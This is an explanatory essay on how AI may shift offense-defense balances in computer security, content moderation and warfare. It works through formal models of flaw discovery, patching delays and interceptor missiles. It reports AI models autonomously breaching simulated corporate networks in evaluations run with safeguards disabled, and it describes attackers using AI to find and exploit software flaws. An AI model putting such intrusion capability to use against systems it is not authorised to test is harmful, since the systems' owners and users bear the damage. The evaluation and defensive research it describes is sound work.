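# How AI could shift the offense-defense balance in many domains at once

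## The claim and how to tell which side gains

The offense-defense balance is the ease of attacking compared with the ease of defending. Scholars of war first used the idea to ask whether taking territory was easier than holding it, and writers on computer security later applied it to break-ins and stolen data. It also applies more broadly, wherever an attacker tries to get something past a defender, who tries to stop, detect or filter it. For example, a student might hand in an essay that someone else wrote, or a spammer might try to get an email through a filter. The terms carry no moral judgment, so a dissident who slips a message past a government censor is the attacker and the censor is the defender.

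Artificial intelligence (AI) gives new tools to both sides in most contests between attackers and defenders. The economist Tom Cunningham claims that it will shift the balance in dozens of areas, and that the structure of each contest determines which side gains. He made the claim in a blog draft dated March 2025, which he has revised since. The draft is still unfinished, with a to-do item at the top and a reminder to fix one step of a derivation. Cunningham calls the theory "enormously loose" by the standards of economics journals, but he wrote it down because the question seemed important enough to justify even a rough account.

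### Four kinds of contest

Cunningham sorts contests by what the attacker does and what the defender can do in reply. Some attackers look for holes, such as a flaw in a program or an unguarded stretch of border. Others forge items and hope the defender accepts them as genuine.

Take holes that the defender can plug. Both sides search, and any hole that the defender finds first is gone for good. If AI makes searching cheaper for everyone, both sides find more, but the supply of holes is limited and each further one is harder to find. Eventually the defender has plugged nearly all of them and the attacker has nothing left to use. Cunningham therefore predicts that AI favors the defender here. (Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, reach the same end point with formal models, though in theirs the attacker gains first.)

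If the defender can find holes but can only watch them, Cunningham predicts that AI favors the attacker. A guard who can watch ten doors does fairly well when guard and burglar know of only twelve, but if a tool shows both of them a hundred, ninety go unwatched. Equipment that nobody can update is one example. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay about an AI model that finds software flaws, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point to internet-connected appliances and industrial machinery, where flaws are easy to find and hard or impossible to repair. They would put such devices behind a restrictive firewall, which is a way of watching the holes without closing them.

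Whether defenders can plug a flaw or only watch it depends partly on how quickly they can repair it. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) extends the argument from software to tax codes, which have loopholes much as programs have flaws. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a country usually needs years to amend its tax law, with lobbyists pressing legislators to leave the loophole alone. The American "carried interest" loophole has survived for decades. Until the law changes, the tax office can only watch a loophole, even if legislators could in principle close it.

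The prediction about watching also depends on a questionable assumption, that AI improves the search for holes but does little for the guard's attention. Cheap cameras with software that flags intruders would help the guard too. Cunningham's own appendix lists "guarding a perimeter" among the contests in which AI helps the defender, which is in tension with his main text. Both can be right if AI makes holes easier to find in one case and easier to cover in the other, but then classifying a contest as "watching" isn't enough to predict which side gains.

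For forgeries, Cunningham gives both sides the same imperfect classifier, a tool that estimates whether an item is genuine. Which side gains as the classifier improves depends on whether the defender can judge what matters from the item alone. A buyer checking the quality of a shipment of wool can do this, so improvement favors the buyer, who is the defender here. As the classifier approaches perfection, the seller can pass inspection only by delivering good wool.

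A buyer who wants an authentic historical letter can judge it only by its appearance, but its authenticity depends on who wrote it and when. A forger can run each attempt through an AI classifier, fix whatever gives it away, and repeat. With a perfect classifier, the forger can make a perfect forgery, which the buyer's copy of the same classifier can't distinguish from a real letter. Cunningham predicts that AI favors the attacker in such cases.

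He lists 18 contests in seven fields. He guesses that the attacker gains in eight of the contests and the defender in seven, and he leaves three open.

| Field | Guess: attacker gains | Guess: defender gains | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfare | Assassination | Camouflage (the side trying to detect it gains) | Battles between robots |
| Computer security | Spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one target) | Breaking into a server; flaws in open-source software | |
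| Education | Cheating on problem sets; cheating on essays | | |
| Research | Forged historical documents; faked data | | |
| Content moderation | Spam with a link; deepfakes | Content that breaks a platform's rules; communication under censorship | Watermarking |
| Work | | Leaks of information; monitoring of productivity | |
| Trade | | | Quality checks on goods |

These verdicts come from a column headed "Guess at benefit" and are not based on measurements. The near-even tally also means little, because Cunningham chose the rows, and adding a few more kinds of forgery would shift the count toward the attacker. Surprisingly, he enters no guess for trade, even though checking goods for quality is his own textbook example of a contest that AI should shift toward the defender.

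### Measuring a balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in 1978, when he wrote about the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, and they arm in turn. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage, because each state can then protect itself without gravely endangering the others. He asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar that an opponent spends on forces that could attack. Separately, he asked whether a state does better to strike or to wait with the forces it already has. Most later writers kept the question about spending and treated the advantage of striking first as a separate subject.

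In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, expressed the offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), use nearly the same ratio. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. On both definitions, a higher ratio is better for the defender.

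Garfinkel and Dafoe found assumptions hidden in these ratios. If 3:1 is a fixed property of the contest, then $6 million must be just enough against $2 million, and so on at every scale. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid that by tying their ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, but they still treat victory as all or nothing. Many attacks succeed by degrees or by chance. So Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success *S* from the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*:

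E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

They derive two measures from it. The ratio-for-success is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success. The success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two budgets. Both can change as *D* grows. Both rise when attacking gets easier, whereas the 3:1 figure would fall.

To illustrate the two measures, suppose the attacker's chance of winning is *A*/(*A* + 3*D*), where *A* and *D* are the attacker's and defender's spending. A defender's dollar then counts three times as much as an attacker's. Against a defender who spends $1 million, the attacker needs $3 million for an even chance, which is a ratio-for-success of one third. With equal budgets, the attacker wins a quarter of the time. Both figures are the same at any scale of spending, so in this special case a single ratio like 3:1 is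 enough to describe the balance.

The offense-defense balance also depends on what the attacker wants, how the attack works and who the opponents are, so Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance. Historians who describe how "the" balance moved over the centuries usually mean the balance between European states trying to seize territory from one another, which covers only one objective and one set of actors. A bank today faces one balance against criminals who search its servers for flaws and another against criminals who telephone its clerks. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, had already advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance. He counted four rival definitions, including one based on technology alone, which gives a single value for the whole international system, and one that depends so heavily on military skill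 that it makes sense only for a particular pair of states.

Lynn-Jones also described a thought experiment for measuring the balance. Two commanders meet at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defender must hold a position and gets a fixed sum to spend on any existing conventional weapons and troops. The attacker gets a larger sum each round until the attacking force wins an agreed share of the time, such as 70 or 90 percent. The attacker's sum at that point is the measure of the balance, and repeating the exercise each year would show the trend. The same procedure would work for spam, with a fixed budget for the filter and a rising one for the spammer. Repeated measurements from before and after AI tools arrived would be direct evidence on Cunningham's guesses.

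Without measurements, people have misjudged even large shifts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note that before the First World War most analysts missed how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance toward defense. They think it is easier to analyze growth in an existing capability than the arrival of a new one, because both sides must learn the new capability's tactics by trial and error. If so, predictions about the effects of cheaper searches for flaws may be somewhat more reliable than predictions that depend on new tactics.

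### Cheaper attacks, more wins, a better society

People discussing how AI affects the offense-defense balance often conflate the resources a task requires, the share of contests each side wins, and the welfare of everyone affected.

Making a task cheaper doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the made-up formula above, if AI triples what each side gets for a dollar, the attacker's chances stay the same. In the contests over holes, the same improvement in search helps the defender if the holes can be plugged and the attacker if they can't. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that offensive uses of AI are often comparatively easy to develop and deploy, and give deepfakes as an example. But the number of people a deepfake fools also depends on whether viewers keep trusting video.

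It is just as easy to assume, without noticing, that people are better off when the defender wins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift toward defense as making harms "less likely and less severe", and a shift toward offense as doing the reverse. Corsi and colleagues make the same assumption when they define defensive applications of AI as those that make society safer. The assumption is reasonable for the dangers these works mainly discuss, such as sabotage of power grids or the design of pathogens, but it fails when the defender is the one doing harm.

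*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case. A surveillance state uses facial recognition against a peaceful protest, and the dissidents put on masks. The state adopts software that can recognize partly covered faces. The dissidents switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, then to specially printed eyeglasses, and the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or their walk. In computer security terms, the dissidents are the attackers throughout, and each improvement in the software's "robustness" helps the police, whether the masked person is a protester or a bank robber.

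Researchers who build these defenses seldom consider that the attacker may be in the right. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined the broader-impact statements in papers about attacks on machine-learning systems at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. Most of the researchers who wrote them assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, and that making a system harder to fool is desirable whatever the system is for. This assumption matters because three of the seven areas where Cunningham guesses that the defender will gain concern censorship, leaks and the monitoring of workers, where plenty of readers will sometimes side with the attacker.

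Even when two rivals deserve equal sympathy, a shift toward defense can make both worse off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024, with Bressler and Dafoe) models arming and war between states. In the model, a strong defensive advantage gives the best outcome, because states can deter attack cheaply. A strong offensive advantage is worse because war is likely, though the wars tend to be short and small. A moderate offensive advantage is worst, because states spend heavily on arms and still fight long, destructive wars. A technology that moved states from a strong to a moderate offensive advantage would therefore help the defender in each battle but leave both sides worse off.

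### Whose work was slow

Another way to predict which side gains is to compare the labor each side needs. Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, argued that AI should help defense on the internet because defense depended more on people. Computers can launch an attack in milliseconds and infect millions of machines. Defenders use computers to scan code and network traffic, but they still need people to tell real attacks from false alarms, work out what is happening and respond. People are slow at this and get bored, so AI that takes over these tasks removes a disadvantage that mostly affected defenders. Schneier added that many of his details were likely to be wrong and that AI would probably bring new asymmetries that nobody could foresee.

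The argument is good for network defense in 2018, when attackers had automated much of their work and defenders had not. In other domains, the same reasoning can imply that the attacker gains. A swindler used to need an hour to research and write a convincing message to a single victim, and a student who wanted to submit someone else's essay had to find and pay a writer. In both cases the attacker depended on slow human work, and AI removes that burden.

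Schneier later grew more worried about computer security. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, warned that AI agents threatened to shift the balance completely toward attackers unless new forms of AI-assisted defense arose. They applied the 2018 labor argument to attackers. Finding and exploiting flaws had required rare expertise, which AI makes available to the average criminal. Since both sides had been short of skilled people, we can't tell from the labor argument alone which gains more. In April 2026, on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan expected the advantage to go to defense "eventually, probably", especially in systems that are easy to check and repair.

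## Computer security: both sides hunt for flaws and defenders can repair them

Software is the standard example of a system whose flaws defenders can repair. Any large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read private data or take control of the machine. A flaw that an attacker knows about but the developers don't is called a "zero-day", because the developers have had zero days to repair it. Once they learn of the flaw, they can write a patch, a change to the code that removes it, and send it to their users. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days against Windows.

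In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers can benefit before defenders do when software flaws become easier to find. How long attackers keep this advantage depends mostly on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find.

### A model of the search

Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender put efforts *A* and *D* into looking for them over some period. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. "The defender" here means everyone who wants the flaws repaired, including the software's makers, its users and friendly researchers. The number of zero-days that the attacker can expect to gain is

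E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first term is the number of flaws that the attacker finds, which can't exceed *N*. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The attacker keeps only the flaws it finds that the defender has missed, because a flaw that both sides know about isn't a zero-day.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

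| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The numbers rise and then fall because the effect of one more unit of effort changes as both sides do more. When each side puts in 2 units, another unit gives the attacker 0.8 of a zero-day, since the defender has missed most of the flaws. Another unit of defense removes only 0.2, because the defender will rarely find a flaw that the attacker already holds. At 5 units the two effects are equal. At 8, another unit of attack adds only 0.2 of a zero-day, while another unit of defense removes 0.8. By then the defender is approaching saturation, the point at which hardly any flaws are left for an attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive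 scaling.

In the model, AI multiplies both sides' efforts. If each side starts with 2 units of effort, a tool that doubles everyone's finds raises the attacker's expected zero-days from 1.6 to 2.4. A tool that quadruples everyone's finds brings the figure back to 1.6, and a fivefold gain brings it to zero. Someone who measured only the effect of doubling would wrongly conclude that these larger gains also favor attackers.

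The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. To find one zero-day on average, the attacker needs 1.25 units of effort if the defender puts in 2, 5 units if the defender puts in 8, and 10 units if the defender puts in 9. If the defender puts in more than 9, the attacker can't expect to find one with any amount of effort, because on average less than one undiscovered flaw remains.

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws does defenders little good, since an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. His argument fits the formula when effort is small compared with the number of flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 20, the two lists will share less than one flaw on average, so the attacker will still have more than 19 after the defender repairs its 20. People searching by hand probably found only a small share of the flaws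 in most software. It's hard to know how much AI has changed this, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program has.

### Overlapping searches and new flaws

The formula treats the two searches as unrelated, but people who use the same tool will tend to find the same flaws. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days, instead of the 2.5 that the formula gives when each side's effort is 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by human searchers, which would favor the defender.

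The overlap helps defenders only if their tools are as good as the attackers'. Some defenders have better ones, because AI companies restrict who can use their strongest models for hacking. But attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, estimates that these are only four to seven months behind the strongest models in hacking ability. The gap used to be six to ten months, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

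The formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add whenever they change the code. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that to win in the long run, defenders must find the large majority of flaws faster than new ones arrive. A team that removes 20 flaws a month while its new code adds 25 falls further behind, even if its search has improved. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, raises a similar worry in a footnote to *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). As programmers rely more on AI, code could become too complicated for people to understand, and its bugs could grow more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

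Mozilla's engineers still expect to run out of flaws to find in Firefox. "The defects are finite," they write. Firefox has a modular design so that people can reason about it, and the engineers had seen no AI-found flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that holds, stronger models will exhaust the known kinds of flaw without constantly uncovering new kinds. The argument is limited because it rests on one browser and the models available in early 2026.

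### What defenders have found

Mozilla's engineers first scanned Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. They then used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more in version 150. In 2025, even one flaw of this kind in a product as well defended as Firefox would have been an emergency.

Mozilla describes the earlier contest as roughly a draw, but on terms that favored attackers. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that limits the damage a malicious page can do, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another that escapes the sandbox. Mozilla's own team looked for both kinds, largely with "fuzzing", in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. But fuzzing reaches some parts of the code better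 than others. Skilled people can find what it misses by reading the code, but they are few and the work is slow. An attacker could spend months of this work on one flaw, whereas Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. AI that can read code cheaply removes much of the attacker's advantage.

The count of 271 doesn't show how close Firefox is to saturation. The jump from 22 suggests that the first AI search found less than a tenth of the flaws present. A team that had stopped at version 148, believing that AI had cleaned up its code, would have been badly mistaken. A later search with a stronger model that found very little would be better evidence of saturation.

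Defenders benefit most when they find a flaw before anyone relies on the product. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It had been through two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic published the attack in July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No one had to install a patch because HAWK had not yet been deployed.

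One way to judge the danger to software already in use is to count the AI-found flaws that attackers have exploited in real attacks. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help against the security company VulnCheck's list of flaws with evidence of exploitation. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. They had exploited one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's search project.

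Garrity concludes that the impact of AI-assisted discovery has been "real but modest" and that access to better models is more likely to help defenders. The low rate of exploitation is good news about the flaws that defenders found and published, but it provides little evidence about flaws that attackers found with AI, because attackers don't publish theirs. Evidence of exploitation also tends to surface months after a flaw becomes public, so the count of 14 will probably grow.

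Attackers have also begun using AI to find software flaws. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a working method of using a previously unknown flaw, that its researchers believe AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have found the exploit in time to prevent that. One case is little evidence of how common such exploits are, because the successful ones are the hardest to detect.

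### Attacking a hardened network

Finding a flaw is only part of breaking into an organization. An intruder usually has to move from one machine to another, collecting passwords and permissions. AISI tests whether AI models can do this in "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with strong security controls. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that the range's designers planned for likely threats, put the design through a security review, and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. In results published on December 1, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run without human help, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'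 UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and its median run cost $168.

An older range called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network, shows the pace of improvement more clearly. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish them all, though in only 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, models were reliably breaking into a much harder network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study by the security company Irregular with OpenAI, reports a similar jump on a set of 226 offensive challenges that use real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

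AISI's conditions favored the attacker in three ways. No one was defending the network during the attack, so the models didn't have to avoid notice or regain access after a defender shut them out. A setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

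The lack of safeguards matters least in the long run, because if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could download a comparable model in the first half of 2027 and strip out any safeguards. The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation, because real companies have alarms and people watching them, and the test didn't measure how often these would have stopped the models.

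A defender could also run the same model against its own network and close the routes it finds, for a price that most companies could afford. In the flaw-discovery model, this would count as a rise in both *A* and *D*. But each company arranges its network differently and has to search for its own weak points, whereas Mozilla can repair Firefox once for all its users. Many companies haven't fixed the easy ones. Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models built by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into real systems. They mostly used simple methods, such as trying passwords that had already leaked, and didn't need a newly discovered flaw.

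### From discovery to an installed patch

After an AI model flags a flaw, someone has to confirm that it's real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and every user has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software. In the first month they found more than ten thousand serious flaws, meaning flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results of that scan as of May 2026:

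| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Checks confirmed 62 percent of the flaws examined as real and serious, which implies nearly 3,900 such flaws among all those flagged. Maintainers had patched about 2 percent of that estimated total and 14 percent of the flaws reported to them. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, so not every reported flaw had been confirmed.

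Anthropic gives three reasons for the low count. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so those patches are missing from the count. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also already overloaded, partly by worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

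Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched, it leaves out the slow cases and makes repair look faster than it is.

Garrity (2026), in *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, found 27 released patches for 1,611 AI-discovered findings by July 21, 2026. Anthropic had already counted 75 patches in May, so the two counts must use different methods, and the lower number does not show a decline over time. Neither count suggests that maintainers were keeping up.

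Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can, because they don't have to persuade a stranger to do the work. Anthropic sells a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Cunningham lists open-source software among the contests that should shift toward defenders. Open code is easy to search for flaws, but the people who must repair it are often volunteers with little time, so the shift may happen more slowly there than in most other areas.

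Slow repair changes the result of the flaw-discovery model, which counts a flaw as useless to the attacker once the defender finds it. Suppose instead that the defender manages to repair only some of its finds during the period, and count the flaws that the attacker has found and can still use. If the defender repairs a share *r*, and neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker has *A* × (*N* − *rD*) / *N* usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort, that gives:

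| Effort by each side | Defender repairs every find | Repairs half | Repairs one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

If defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, better search tools keep helping the attacker until both sides have found everything, and the later phase that favors defenders never arrives. Project Glasswing's repair rate of one in seven is too low for a long-term estimate because so many of the reports were new. But the table shows why faster patching may now help defenders more than better search.

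A patch protects users only after they install it. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws. The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years, so they mostly describe conditions before the surge in AI discoveries. Old flaws stay useful to attackers for a long time. About halfway through 2026, Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's security research arm, found that 46 percent of the flaws on a list of actively exploited ones dated from 2025 or earlier.

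A patch can help attackers by revealing a flaw they would otherwise have missed. They can compare the program before and after the change, work out where the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take skill and time, but AI can do much of it. The flaw-discovery model doesn't capture this effect, because in it a defender's discovery can only hurt the attacker.

The best evidence that this is happening comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), the group counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. Subtracting zero-days from the totals shows that exploited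 flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and public announcements than to search for new flaws, but the monthly numbers are small.

One of their examples shows how little time defenders can have. An autonomous AI agent built by the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a product for remote access to computers. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. An organization that took the median time to install the patch would have been exposed for 87 days. Late patching may also leave an intruder inside. After attackers exploited zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler, an executive at the security firm Mandiant advised customers to check for a break-in before patching, because a patch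 doesn't remove an intruder who already has access.

Garrity's figures show less change than Google's. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, nearly the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck's list is broader, with 495 newly exploited flaws in six months compared with Google's 141 in eight months, and many of its entries are flaws in website add-ons. Google's count also includes the jump in August. The two sets of figures are compatible if attackers have sped up mainly against the more important products, or mainly since the summer, but neither source establishes this.

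Defenders have far more flaws to deal with than before. Monthly public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *Google* (Greig 2026), a news story about the same study, reports that the year's total had passed 67,000 by September and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. Most of these flaws were presumably in the software before anyone reported them, so the rise partly reflects better searching. Defenders can leave many of them unrepaired for a while. Cisco Talos looked at about 3,700 flaws with the highest severity scores and found that 95 percent had less than a 5 percent estimated chance of exploitation. A company that repairs the likely targets first can get much of the benefit without repairing every flaw.

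### Why defense takes longer to automate

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that defenders can easily automate the slow steps of their work, even if AI can find flaws and write patches. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers because attacking is largely a technical problem, while defense also depends on getting an organization to act. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep pace.

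Mistakes do much more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can let an AI agent try a hundred things and lose little when ninety-nine fail. A hospital that gives an agent the same freedom on its own network risks shutting down the system that holds its patient records. So the hospital will want to test each patch, schedule the work and have someone approve it, and the people who do this have other duties. A better model can make the testing quicker, but the hospital will still need all of these steps.

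Chismon's argument is most convincing for organizations that run other people's software on old equipment. It applies much less to Mozilla, which controls its own code and had its security team work on little else until the flaws were fixed. The argument also describes the present, and organizations can change how they approve repairs. Some already have a reason to do so, because a US government directive cited by Garrity recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

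Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded in 2025 that whether AI favors attackers or defenders varies across computer security. The evidence from 2026 supports him. The same AI model that helps Mozilla remove flaws from its browser may, for some time, mostly help attackers targeting factories whose equipment nobody updates. Smaller companies could become less safe because many attacks on them have not been worth the effort until now. Moody's analysts expect AI to make these companies more profitable targets by lowering the cost of an attack.

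In September 2026 Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks. The Moody's analysts think that high computing costs and limited access to the strongest models are holding attackers back, and that both barriers are probably temporary. A typical successful run against AISI's hardest network cost $168, so the cost barrier may already be low for anyone who can access such a model.

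## Warfare: defenders must cover many approaches

An army can seldom close off a valley or a stretch of airspace permanently, the way a company can close off an attack by fixing a software flaw. It can post troops or air defenses there, but the approach opens again when they leave or the enemy destroys them. Because the attacker chooses where to strike, knowing every approach doesn't help much unless the army can guard them all at once.

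### A model of an invasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a model of this problem to go with their model of flaw discovery. An attacker with force *A* wants to get through a front with *N* possible points of attack. The defender, with force *D*, can't tell which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points.

Troops behind cover have an advantage over troops crossing open ground, so the attacker has to outnumber the defender at a point by some ratio *B* to break through there. A military rule of thumb puts *B* at three. There is also a limit to how many troops can usefully fight at one point, because crowded troops block one another and give enemy artillery an easy target. Call the most that fits at a point one unit of force. If the attacker has a whole number of units, up to *N*, the force it can expect to get through is

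E[*S*] = *A* × (1 − *B* × *D* / *N*)

or zero if the bracket is negative. With ten points and a required ratio of 2:1, equal forces give these results:

| Force on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Gets through at each attacked point | Total that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

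For instance, if each side has two units, the attacker sends one to each of two points. Each attacking unit meets 0.2 units of defenders and loses twice that, 0.4, beating them. The remaining 0.6 gets through.

As in the search for software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With five units, the defender can hold off an attacker of any size, because at most one unit can attack at each point and half a unit is enough to stop it. Without this limit on crowding, an attacker with five units could send them all to one point, lose one unit beating the half unit there, and get four through.

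The model leaves out reinforcements and treats all points as identical, but Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to such assumptions don't change the basic pattern. A much more detailed 1991 model by the military analyst Stephen Biddle and colleagues has the same rise and fall.

France's Maginot Line shows the danger of fortifying only part of a front. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make Germany guard many possible landing sites, then massed their troops at five beaches in Normandy. At least one beach was so congested that it could hardly have taken more troops. If both sides had had far larger armies, Germany could have defended every plausible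 site more comfortably.

### Swarms and missiles

AI and robotics could multiply the weapons on each side much faster than any country can raise troops. Whether this eventually helps the defender depends on whether it has enough weapons to cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that a large enough swarm of defensive drones could cover all the airspace around a target against attacking drones. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn.

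They doubt that missiles can do it. An interceptor missile can miss, and a defender who launches huge numbers of them at once risks having them interfere with one another. Suppose that *A* missiles attack a ship, which fires *D* interceptors spread evenly among them, and that each interceptor has a chance *P* of hitting its target. If every missile that gets through strikes the ship, the expected number of strikes is

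E[*S*] = *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, 9 percent of the missiles get through. That is about one missile in an attack of ten and nine in an attack of a hundred, so the attacker benefits when both arsenals grow at the same rate. Better accuracy helps the defender. Raising each interceptor's chance of hitting to 90 percent would cut the share that gets through to 1 percent. AI could therefore help either side, depending on whether it does more to increase the number of weapons or the accuracy of interceptors.

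Russia's drone campaign against Ukraine has so far looked more like the missile case. Its main weapon has been the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range propeller drone that explodes on its target. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers more than 14,700 one-way attack drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024, or about 540 a month. Around 10 percent reached their targets.

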